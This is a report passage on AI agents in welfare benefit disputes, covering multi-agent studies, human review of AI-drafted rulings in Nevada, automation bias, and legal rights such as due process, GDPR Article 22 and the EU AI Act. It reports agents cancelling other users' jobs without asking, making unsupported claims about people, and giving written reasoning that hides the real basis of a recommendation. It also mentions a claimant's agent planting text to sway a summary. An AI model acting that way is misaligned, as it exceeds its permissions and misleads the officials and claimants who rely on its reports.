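These results apply best to settlement offers, such as the one the DWP made to K over the phone. An agent that revealed the lowest award its user would accept could cost her money every week for years. The results apply less well to ordinary decisions, because claimants can't negotiate rates set by law. However, claimants may be even less likely than Anthropic's employees to notice they have a weak agent. The employees saw the results of all four runs, whereas a claimant sees one refusal and doesn't know what a better agent would have achieved.

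The agency decides the case, an advantage that no bargaining experiment reproduces. Even a very capable agent acting for the claimant can lose to a simple program that refuses everyone with a gap in their register entry.

### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Claimants' agents also affect each other when they compete for the same appointments or hearings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent serving all the users. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings: a computing budget, a software release, group bookings and a medical clinic.

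The clinic is the setting most like a benefits office. Its calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving another patient's routine appointment. A run counted as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In half the scenarios, patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in the rest, the facts arrived over several calls.

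| Model | Facts in one call: own agents | Facts in one call: one agent for all | Facts over several calls: own agents | Facts over several calls: one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 83% | 70% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 89% | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 97% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 83% | 92% | 68% | 76% |

Missing information was only part of the problem. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew all of those facts by the end. Letting agents message each other did not reliably help either, since teams that could use only the shared notes and calendar usually did as well.

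Clear instructions helped far more. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, in both cases above the single agent's rate.

Benefit claims also arrive in pieces, such as a form in March and a hospital letter in May, so the difficulty with scattered facts probably applies to them. The single agent's success is harder to apply. In the clinic that agent had no reason to favour anyone, but a benefits office would most likely use the agency's own agent, and a claimant who disputes a debt needs someone on their side. A single agent could sensibly allocate hearing dates, while each claimant kept their own agent to argue their case.

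Some of the bad behaviour in the other settings should be easy to prevent. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without asking. A benefits portal wouldn't let one claimant's agent cancel another's hearing.

### Several agents inside the agency

An agency may also divide a case among its agents, with one reading the evidence, another calculating the award and a third writing the letter. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how responsibility can get lost in such a team. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

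The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They used five Claude models and ran most versions about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

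Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most effective approach was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anything, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

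An agency's agents could fail in the same way. The agent that calculates a debt might notice that the wages look averaged but leave it to the agent that handles evidence. But the gap is unlikely to be the same size. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the link to responsibility was weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues also studied only agents with a shared goal, so their results are weak evidence about disputes between an agency's agent and a claimant's.

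### Health insurance in the United States

AI is also used on both sides of American health insurance disputes. Some insurers use software to help decide which treatments to refuse, and patients and doctors can use AI to write appeals. Many of these disputes concern private insurance, but some involve Medicare and Medicaid plans that private companies run and the government pays for.

An insurer can keep some of the money it doesn't spend on treatment, so it has a more direct reason than a benefits agency to answer better appeals with tougher screening. Agencies face such pressure too, as Robodebt's savings targets showed. Another difference is that patients often have a doctor who supports the appeal, while many benefit claimants have nobody. Because of these differences, escalation in health insurance would suggest that the same could happen in benefits offices, but not that it will.

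### Settling plain errors within minutes

Two agents could also shorten disputes by exchanging records instead of persuasive letters. Take the woman in the Robodebt example, whose yearly wages the department spread over 26 fortnights. With her permission, her agent could get her pay records from her employer in a standard format and send them to the agency's agent, which would recalculate the debt and find that it was zero.

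INSS has already granted pensions to bereaved relatives within 12 hours when the register was complete. A claimant's agent could check the register entry before the claim is submitted and ask for a missing date to be added. Schmitz and colleagues note that standard data formats let agencies process some cases without staff, but changing a service on this scale can take years. A smaller step is to make claims easy to verify, as South Korea did with a service that checks whether the case numbers in court filings are genuine.

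More capable agents may also be better at finding a solution that suits both sides. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gains, compared with 91.0% for the least capable. This finding may carry over to obvious mistakes, which an agency and a claimant both want to correct with little effort. It is less relevant when one side's gain is the other's loss.

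Evidence should come directly from the employer or the bank, because agents can't be relied on to report facts accurately. When Paliskara and colleagues had users' agents arrange group meals and trips, the agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models.

Agents in that setting also often placed the order before reading a message about what somebody needed. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read everything. Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of these cases with the rule, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. An agency could also block every refusal until its software had read all the documents the claimant had sent. That might have spared Nathan Gazza, whose faxed form MiDAS could not read.

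Fast settlement suits errors that a document can prove, such as a wrong rent figure or a missing payslip. Deciding whether somebody can cook "safely" will still take judgment. If the agency's agent fixes 500 identical errors in a week without flagging them, someone still has to notice the pattern.

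## Can human officials still check decisions prepared by AI?

An agency that lets AI prepare its decisions will usually promise that an official checks each one. To check properly, the official needs enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and the authority to depart from its recommendation. They must also not be penalized for doing so.

The older systems had human checks too, but Robodebt's staff had no say in whether averaging was lawful, and Dutch officials didn't know why the risk model had picked a case. In Michigan, nearly half the fraud findings that an investigator had handled were still wrong.

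### How long an official has for each case

Suppose ten officials each spend 30 hours a week checking decisions that AI has drafted. Together they have 18,000 minutes, however many cases arrive.

| Cases a week | Minutes per case | Pages an official can read, at two minutes a page |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 15 |
| 900 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,800 | 10 | 5 |
| 3,600 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

These numbers are invented, but smaller increases would also reduce the time available for each case. If the caseload grew by 31%, as objections to German jobcentres did in the first seven months of 2026, the 30 minutes would fall to about 23. If it grew by 125%, as the urgent court cases did, they would fall to about 13. Longer files would add to the problem, since at two minutes a page, a 20-page submission takes 40 minutes to read, which is more than the officials have even at 600 cases a week.

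An agency in this position can have its officials review every draft briefly or some of them carefully. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and officials catch 20% of the mistakes in a ten-minute review and 80% in a 20-minute review. If they have 10,000 minutes, they would catch 20 mistakes by reviewing every draft briefly and 40 by reviewing a random half carefully. The second plan corrects more errors, but 500 people get a decision that no official has read.

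Officials with heavy workloads may not welcome having to check decisions. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. The officials described colleagues so busy that overseeing an imperfect digital tool felt like another burden. Their agencies also tended to approve a system once and review it again only when something changed. The sample is small and came from a course on AI, but the officials Lipsky studied long before AI also took shortcuts because they lacked time.

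### Do officials defer to algorithms?

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers have found it fairly consistently in aviation and medicine. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because it came from a machine. According to the research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely on software too much, while having to answer for a decision makes them rely on it less.

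Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for this bias in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The second and third experiments also varied a teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, or following the advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

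| Experiment | Participants | Did they defer more to the algorithm than to the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, but the evidence was weak |
| 3 | 1,345, all civil servants | No | No |

The stereotype effect in the second experiment was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it checks for a difference in only one direction. The effect did not appear in the largest experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, by then a national scandal, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is possible, but the earlier result may also have been due to chance.

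The lack of automation bias in these experiments doesn't show that officials would catch bad AI advice. The experiments compared responses to a machine's advice with responses to an expert's, so participants who accepted too much bad advice from both equally would show no difference. Participants also made their decision in a survey, whereas a caseworker may see thousands of drafts. The researchers warn that deference could grow as officials get used to AI.

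Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *‘Just like I thought’* that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to that trust. In a benefits office, an official who suspects most claimants of exaggerating might accept a mistaken refusal but look for faults in a correct approval, so the review would catch only errors in claimants' favour.

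The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace, an American child abuse hotline where software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them.

In all these studies, the advice was a score or a short recommendation. A language model can give the official a finished ruling with reasons. Rewriting that ruling takes more work than signing it, so a busy official may accept drafts more often than these studies would suggest.

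### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) has developed a system in which AI drafts the ruling and a person signs it. When somebody challenges a decision about unemployment benefit, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling within 30 days. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) and Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describe how the new process is meant to work:

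1. The referee holds the hearing on Zoom, and software transcribes it.
2. A Google system takes the transcript and the documents, and searches a database of Nevada's unemployment law and past appeals.
3. It drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
4. The referee checks the draft and the law it cites, then signs or revises it. If the referee disagrees with the draft, DETR investigates why.

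A Google representative told state legislators in May 2024 that the system does not make decisions, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Joint Interim Standing Committee on Commerce and Labor Draft Minutes* (2024). That is formally true as long as the referee actually checks its output.

DETR has raised its estimate of how long the human check takes. In May 2025 its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the AI needed two minutes for a draft and the referee another three to five. By March 2026 the estimate was five minutes for the draft and 10 to 30 for the human review, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

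At the newer speeds, a ruling that takes three hours by hand would take 15 to 35 minutes. A very simple ruling takes about 15 minutes by hand, so the AI would save no time on it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from complicated cases, which are also the hardest to check. A hearing can last five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript would be 45,000 words long and take three hours to read at 250 words a minute, so a referee with 30 minutes has to rely largely on memory and notes.

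Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the time savings only happen "if the review is very cursory". This somewhat overstates the problem, because referees spend part of their time finding the right law and typing the ruling, and AI could save that time without making them think less about the case. But the estimated three to five minutes left little time for more than a cursory look.

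Nevada's referees have a big advantage over most reviewers because they were at the hearing. If the draft says a waitress quit and the referee remembers her describing how she was fired, the referee can catch the mistake without opening the file. Referees also have the authority to change the draft.

It is less clear whether disagreeing carries a penalty. Investigating each disagreement is a good way to find faults in the software, but it could also discourage referees from disagreeing. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll predicts that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will become "the bottleneck". He gives no evidence that this has happened. He also treats automation bias among officials as settled, which the Dutch experiments don't support.

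### What is known about the results in Nevada

The contract requires a 90% success rate, measured by the share of the system's decisions that state workers consider correct. DETR tested the system on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed some of the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent that both problems had been fixed, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

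At exactly 90% accuracy, referees would have to find the 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. Courts can miss such errors. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) mentions two US federal judges whose staff used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and referred to people who weren't in the case. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a Nevada court can't replace the referee's view of the facts with its own, so an invented fact might survive once a referee has signed the decision.

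A more accurate system would leave fewer mistakes to find, but referees might stop looking for them. Someone who has signed 200 good drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. State senator Skip Daly expects this: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

The dates cast doubt on early claims of success. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that in June 2024 the agency hoped to start using the AI that summer. Stanfield spoke in May 2025 as if the system were already in use, and said the backlog of appeals was "pretty much caught up now". Yet in March 2026 DETR was still testing the system and expected to launch it within weeks. The backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 cases in 2023 to under 5,000 by September 2024, so the AI can't have caused most of the improvement.

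As of early December 2026, DETR does not appear to have published any results. The share of drafts that referees revise would be useful but hard to interpret by itself. A revision rate of 2% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the referees have stopped reading them. Finding out which is true would require independently checking a sample of signed rulings.

### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

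Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people often can't do what the policies ask, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes. Second, if people trust the checks anyway, agencies can adopt faulty algorithms more easily. The agency and the supplier can then avoid responsibility for the harm, and the blame falls on the frontline official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

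Parts of this fit Nevada, where Sewell has answered concerns about the AI by promising that a person will review everything it produces. If a bad ruling gets through, it will carry the referee's name, although other people chose the software, the accuracy target and the time allowed for review. Green has also pointed out that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

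He would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Nevada would have had to show that referees catch wrong drafts in the 10 to 30 minutes they have.

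Staff in the hotline study did override many wrong scores, which is evidence against the strongest version of Green's first point. A broader objection is that officials also make mistakes without AI, as the wide differences between US disability judges suggest. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that we have to accept some risk from both humans and AI, and should use only tools that are at least as good as a person.

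This is a good reason not to ban AI drafts, but it doesn't show that the human check is worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that referees working alone get 120 of 1,000 cases wrong, the AI gets 100 wrong, and referees who check its drafts wrongly change 2% of the correct ones, or 18 cases. If the referees catch half of the AI's mistakes, 68 decisions end up wrong, fewer than either would get wrong alone. If they catch only a tenth, 108 end up wrong, which is still better than the referees alone but slightly worse than the AI alone.

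Green and Perez disagree less than it seems. Green accepts that algorithms can make better predictions than officials, and both want evidence before an agency puts a tool into use. It is harder to say what evidence would be enough. A system could make fewer mistakes than people overall but make the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, which an average error rate would not show. In Arkansas, for example, people with cerebral palsy lost hours of home care because of one coding error.

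Pasquale argues that, however low the error rate, a ruling should come from a person who has thought about the case and can appreciate what losing would mean for the claimant. On this view, a referee who signs a correct draft without engaging with it has still failed the claimant. Pasquale also acknowledges Adam Samaha's contrary position that rubber-stamping is sometimes a reasonable way for overloaded officials to make decent decisions without using too many resources. A claimant who has waited months for rent money may well prefer a quick, correct answer to a slower one from an official who has thought about the case.

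### When the official reads neither original

A Nevada referee at least hears the claimant speak. Many other benefit decisions are based on a file, which AI can summarise before the official opens it. If the claimant's agent expands her answers and the agency's agent then shortens them, as in the example of the woman who left the gas on, the official sees neither what she said nor what her agent wrote. What follows is inferred from how these two steps work and is not a finding about any agency.

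Suppose five facts matter to her claim. Her agent has a 95% chance of including each fact, and the agency's summary has a 90% chance of keeping each one it receives. If these chances are independent, each fact has a 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 chance of reaching the official, and the chance that all five do is 0.855⁵, or about 46%. Each agent looks reliable when tested separately, but the official would miss at least one important fact in more than half of such claims.

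The official can look up a law that the summary cites, but has no similar way to notice a missing fact. Linking each sentence of the summary to a page in the file would help the official check those sentences, but not find omitted facts.

Summaries can also remove the signs that something is wrong. Someone who reads the whole file might notice that two dates conflict, or that the description of a bad day could be about anybody. The summary may put the claimant's own words, her agent's guesses and any invented details into the same neutral sentences. Her agent might even add a passage to the file to influence the summary, and an official who read only the summary would never see that passage.

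AI agents that compile evidence make small discretionary decisions about what to include and how to present it, according to Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. They also analysed 1,304 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI agents. None of the benchmarks met all their criteria for public agencies, which include realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will pick the right facts from a disability claim.

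Australian courts dealt with a similar problem before AI. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a case about land that First Nations women considered sacred, a minister had relied on a summary of people's submissions instead of considering them himself. One judge wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would then be considering somebody else's view of the submissions. The ruling concerned a minister's duty under one law, so it doesn't settle what a benefits official has to read.

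Pasquale, who discusses the case, accepts that a minister needn't read every page when there are more than 700, but thinks the core arguments deserve personal attention. That compromise is sensible if the official can tell which arguments are central, but an official who has only the summary also depends on the AI to identify them. The official could instead start with the claimant's original answers, as they were before her agent expanded them, and then use the summary to find the supporting evidence. This would take some of the time the summary was meant to save, and it works only if the claimant's agent has kept the original answers and she agrees to share them.

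Officials still need to read the case file, even when the AI explains its reasoning. Many models write out steps before they answer, but these steps may not show what led to the answer. A model might recommend refusing a claim because it resembles claims refused in the past, yet write only about the medical evidence. The official could check every written step, find nothing wrong, and still not know why the model recommended a refusal.

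## Which legal rights apply, and who answers for a wrong decision?

A claimant who thinks an official merely signed what the software wrote usually has to show that the agency broke a specific duty, such as the duty to hear her, give reasons or have a person decide. She usually can't sue over the use of AI alone. Judges and legislators created most of these duties with human officials in mind, so courts are still working out how they apply to software. Hardly any of the case law involves an AI agent acting for the claimant.

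### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after a senior official reviewed the file. The recipient could submit a written statement beforehand, but could speak to an independent hearing officer only after the payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court held that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Brennan (1970) wrote for the majority that a person with nothing to live on has to spend her time finding food and rent, which makes it harder to fight the decision.

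He gave several reasons why a letter was not enough. Writing was "an unrealistic option for most recipients", who lacked the education to do it well and couldn't get professional help. A letter also can't adapt to what the official seems to find important, and is a poor basis for judging whether the sender is telling the truth. AI agents greatly weaken the first reason, and weaken the second if they can answer an official's questions as they come up. The third gets stronger, because a letter written by software reveals even less about the sender's honesty.

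Brennan also thought it unsafe to let a caseworker present a recipient's side after gathering the facts against her. The same objection would apply to a government-supplied agent, such as Britain's planned GOV.UK Companion, if it ever argued claimants' cases.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court declined to extend this right to people losing disability benefits, holding that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough. It reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, that the decision to end them relied mostly on medical reports, and that a detailed questionnaire let people make their case in writing. Courts still weigh the three factors set out in the ruling. The effects of AI in this table are inferences.

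| What courts weigh | If claims and appeals are cheap to write | If cases are cheap to process |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant stands to lose | The same benefit, but perhaps for longer if the queue grows | The same benefit, but perhaps for a shorter time |
| The risk of a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help | Better letters make an oral hearing less necessary, unless honesty is in dispute | One fault can affect thousands of cases, so testing the software is worth more |
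| The cost to the government | More people ask for a hearing | Each hearing may cost less |

Suppose an agency stops 10,000 people's benefits a year, 5% of them demand a hearing, and each hearing costs $400, for a total of $200,000. If AI agents raise the share to 40% and AI halves the cost of a hearing, the total rises to $800,000. The government could then argue that hearings have become too expensive to offer before benefits stop, just as more people are using them. In *Goldberg*, New York pointed out that most people accepted the loss of their benefits without a challenge, so the right to a hearing has always been cheaper because few people used it. A court could answer that if claimants win many of the extra hearings, the risk of a mistake must be high, which is a reason to keep the hearings.

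An Idaho case shows what the test can achieve against faulty software. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for disabled adults to live at home instead of in an institution. Assessors recorded each person's needs, and a "budget tool" turned the answers into a yearly spending limit. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the state started building the tool with 3,512 records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and then excluded others with missing or unbelievable data, which left 733. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million.

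The state estimated that the tool set too low a budget for 10% to 15% of participants. Staff could once reconsider the tool's budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. People with low budgets were presumably more likely to ask for this, so the 62% doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong. But the state then abolished this step and never checked how many people the tool gave too little.

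Appeals could not make up for that. To get more money, participants had to show a need related to "health and safety", a term no rule defined. If the first reviewer refused, participants didn't learn why. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal. A coordinator testified that none of her clients could have prepared an appeal without a lot of help.

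The judge held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process. He went further than the federal court in Arkansas, which had faulted only the notice. He ordered the state to write standards, give reasons, and plan regular tests of the tool. The state also had to find each participant a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. According to Inlander's *Federal judge rules that Idaho department made 'arbitrary' cuts to disability funding* (2016), he also ordered the state to restore $30 million in funding.

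An AI agent could have gathered many of the documents for such an appeal but probably wouldn't have satisfied the order. The judge wanted a commitment from a person, and many of these participants couldn't have checked what an agent wrote for them.

### Reasons a claimant can use

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. An Austrian case settled much of what this means. A phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, ruled that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The description had to let the customer understand which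 of her data had been used and how, and handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

The court suggested that one good way to do this is to explain how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. In the earlier Robodebt example, most recipients could have spotted the error without a lawyer if their letters had included an explanation such as "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 a fortnight from January to June. If you earned nothing in those months, you owe nothing."

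A language model's written reasoning may not reveal the principles behind its recommendation. An agency could instead test whether a particular fact affects the recommendation by changing only that fact and rerunning the case several times.

Suppliers often object that their methods are secret. The CJEU held that a company must then show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho called its formula a trade secret until a court made the state publish it, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which opposed the state in the case. Courthouse News reports that the appeals court in that case held that a notice must give reasons in enough detail for the person to "prepare a responsive defense".

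Dutch courts reached a similar conclusion in a dispute over nature permits. AERIUS is software that calculates how much nitrogen a project such as a new cattle shed would deposit on protected land. Opponents of a permit could see the result but had trouble checking how the software had reached it. In May 2017, the Council of State required the authorities to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind a decision based on the software fully, in good time and without being asked. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, criticised legal journals for overlooking this part of the ruling.

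The rule is based on equality of arms, the principle that neither side in a dispute should have a large advantage in presenting its case. A second AERIUS ruling in 2018 limited the duty (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026, *Netherlands*). An agency must explain its choices about data specific to the case, but it has to release the standard dataset only if a party says it needs the data for an appeal. That was a sensible compromise when few people could have used the full dataset. A claimant's agent could analyse it in minutes, so agencies should expect many more requests.

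Disclosing the software would have done little for the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, because their debts came from a reading of the law that the same court was still upholding in 2017.

### A decision by a person

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software alone makes about a person and that have legal or similarly serious effects. For years it was unclear whether an organisation could avoid this restriction by buying a score from somebody else. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA regarded the bank's refusal of a loan as the decision, and its own score as preparation for it.

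The court disagreed, because a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the score counted only as preparation, nobody would have to comply with Article 22. Article 22 therefore applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

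This reasoning could apply to an official who signs nearly everything AI drafts. If a European benefits office had a system like Nevada's and its staff followed 98% of the drafts, a claimant could argue that the draft was the real decision. The office could reply that the drafts were good, but evidence that staff had read the files would help its case more than the 98% figure. The reasoning is harder to apply to the Dutch childcare risk model, because a high score did not lead directly to a refusal.

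Article 22 also limits governments less than it appears to, because a country can pass a law allowing automated decisions if it adds suitable safeguards. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, the Netherlands has a general exemption of this kind for decisions that don't involve profiling. They conclude that data protection law therefore does little to limit how Dutch authorities use algorithms.

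The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now let software alone make most kinds of significant decision, provided they tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. People therefore have more protection in a PIP decision, which depends on medical evidence, than in one about their earnings. The rules apply in both cases unless a human had "meaningful" involvement in the decision.

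The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Authorities that use such a system will have to arrange human oversight, assess its effect on people's rights, and tell those affected that it is in use. A person can also demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot were not delayed and have applied since August, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

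Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only provided more time. For claimants, though, the Act may demand too little. It covers systems that infer how to produce an output, so it probably excludes fixed formulas like Robodebt's averaging. It also exempts some tools that only prepare an assessment, so software that summarises a file might be exempt unless it also profiles the person. The credit-score ruling closed a similar gap in the GDPR, but it doesn't automatically apply to the Act.

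Under older law in Britain and Australia, a court can also set aside a decision if the official gave up their discretion, which Pasquale notes could include relying too heavily on software. American law has no equivalent doctrine. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), US federal rules issued in 2024 required agencies to notify people about some uses of AI and let them opt out, but the government removed both requirements in April 2025. It kept the requirements for human oversight and appeals.

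### Is there a decision to challenge?

In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer, Pintarich, a letter suggesting that he could settle his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. An official had typed some details into a template and hadn't checked the letter the computer produced. Pintarich paid, but the tax office demanded more interest. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), two of three Federal Court judges ruled against him. They held that a decision requires somebody to have reached a conclusion in their mind, and that nobody had concluded he could stop paying interest.

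The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that the law's idea of a decision has to keep up with technology. Otherwise, if an agency's AI agent sends out an award that no official considered, the agency could later say that it had never decided to pay. And if the agent sends a refusal, the claimant might have no decision to appeal.

Australian benefit claimants are mostly safe from this problem because social security law treats a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department. That settles who made the decision, but it doesn't make the decision right, as Robodebt showed. In November 2024, the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the legal framework for automated decisions that the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended. Separately, from 10 December 2026, privacy law will require agencies to list in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that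 software makes or substantially helps to make. A claimant still won't be able to learn from these policies whether software decided her own case.

Dutch law has a different gap. A claimant can challenge a refusal in an administrative court but, as Verboeket and van den Brink explain, cannot challenge an agency's choice to use an algorithm there. Anyone who wants to challenge the system itself has to go to the civil courts, as campaigners did successfully in 2020 against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. Even if a claimant's agent filed a thousand separate appeals, they would not put the system as a whole before a judge.

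### Who answers at the agency

The agency is almost always the first to answer for a wrong decision. An authority remains responsible for following the rules even if it outsources the work, according to Verboeket and van den Brink. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own bad advice, and made the airline compensate the customer.

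Bad advice from a government can be harder to put right. Charles Richmond asked a US government employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He relied on the wrong answer and lost six months of payments. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the government could not pay him the money, because no statute authorised it. Someone misled by a federal benefits chatbot would probably face the same obstacle, though she might still use a record of the conversation to show that she had acted honestly.

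Ministers answer mainly to parliament and rarely pay anything themselves. The plaintiffs in Idaho sued Richard Armstrong only in his official capacity as head of the department, so they were in effect suing the state. Officials seldom pay either. Two supervisors in the Michigan case had immunity, and in England and Australia the main claim against an individual official requires bad faith or something close to it. An official who carelessly signed an AI draft would normally answer to their manager.

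A supplier's responsibility depends largely on its contract with the agency. The agency can demand test results, records and compensation for faults, but a claimant is usually not a party to the contract and can't enforce it. The credit-score ruling offers her a more direct route, because the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the company that produces the score as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The same could apply to a firm that scores claimants itself and sells the results to agencies, but probably not to one that only supplies software for the agency to run.

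### Who answers for the claimant's agent

A law centre that represents a claimant is responsible for its work and can compensate her if it makes a careless mistake. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no money to compensate her. An agency will therefore probably treat whatever the agent sends in the claimant's name as her own statement. This is an inference from general legal principles, since no reported benefits case appears to address the point.

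The consequences depend on what went wrong:

- **A false statement.** In Britain, benefit fraud requires dishonesty or knowledge, so a claimant who honestly trusted her agent should not be convicted. She could still face a £50 penalty if she was negligent and the statement led to an overpayment. Signing six pages without reading them might well count.
- **A missed deadline.** Officials and tribunals can often accept a late challenge for a good reason. Whether "my agent stopped working" is a good reason would be for them to decide, and a claimant who never checked on the agent would have a weaker case.
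- **An invented citation.** In a 2025 English case about housing for a homeless man, a judge ordered his lawyers to pay costs after they cited cases that didn't exist. A claimant without a lawyer has nobody else to blame. Tribunals that hear British benefit appeals can't order anyone to pay costs, so she would lose time and credibility but no money.

Pintarich couldn't hold the tax office to a letter its computer had produced, but a claimant would probably be held to a form her agent had produced. The cases differ in that a benefits form normally includes a declaration that the answers are true. Still, claimants bear more of the risk than agencies do when nobody reads what the software wrote.

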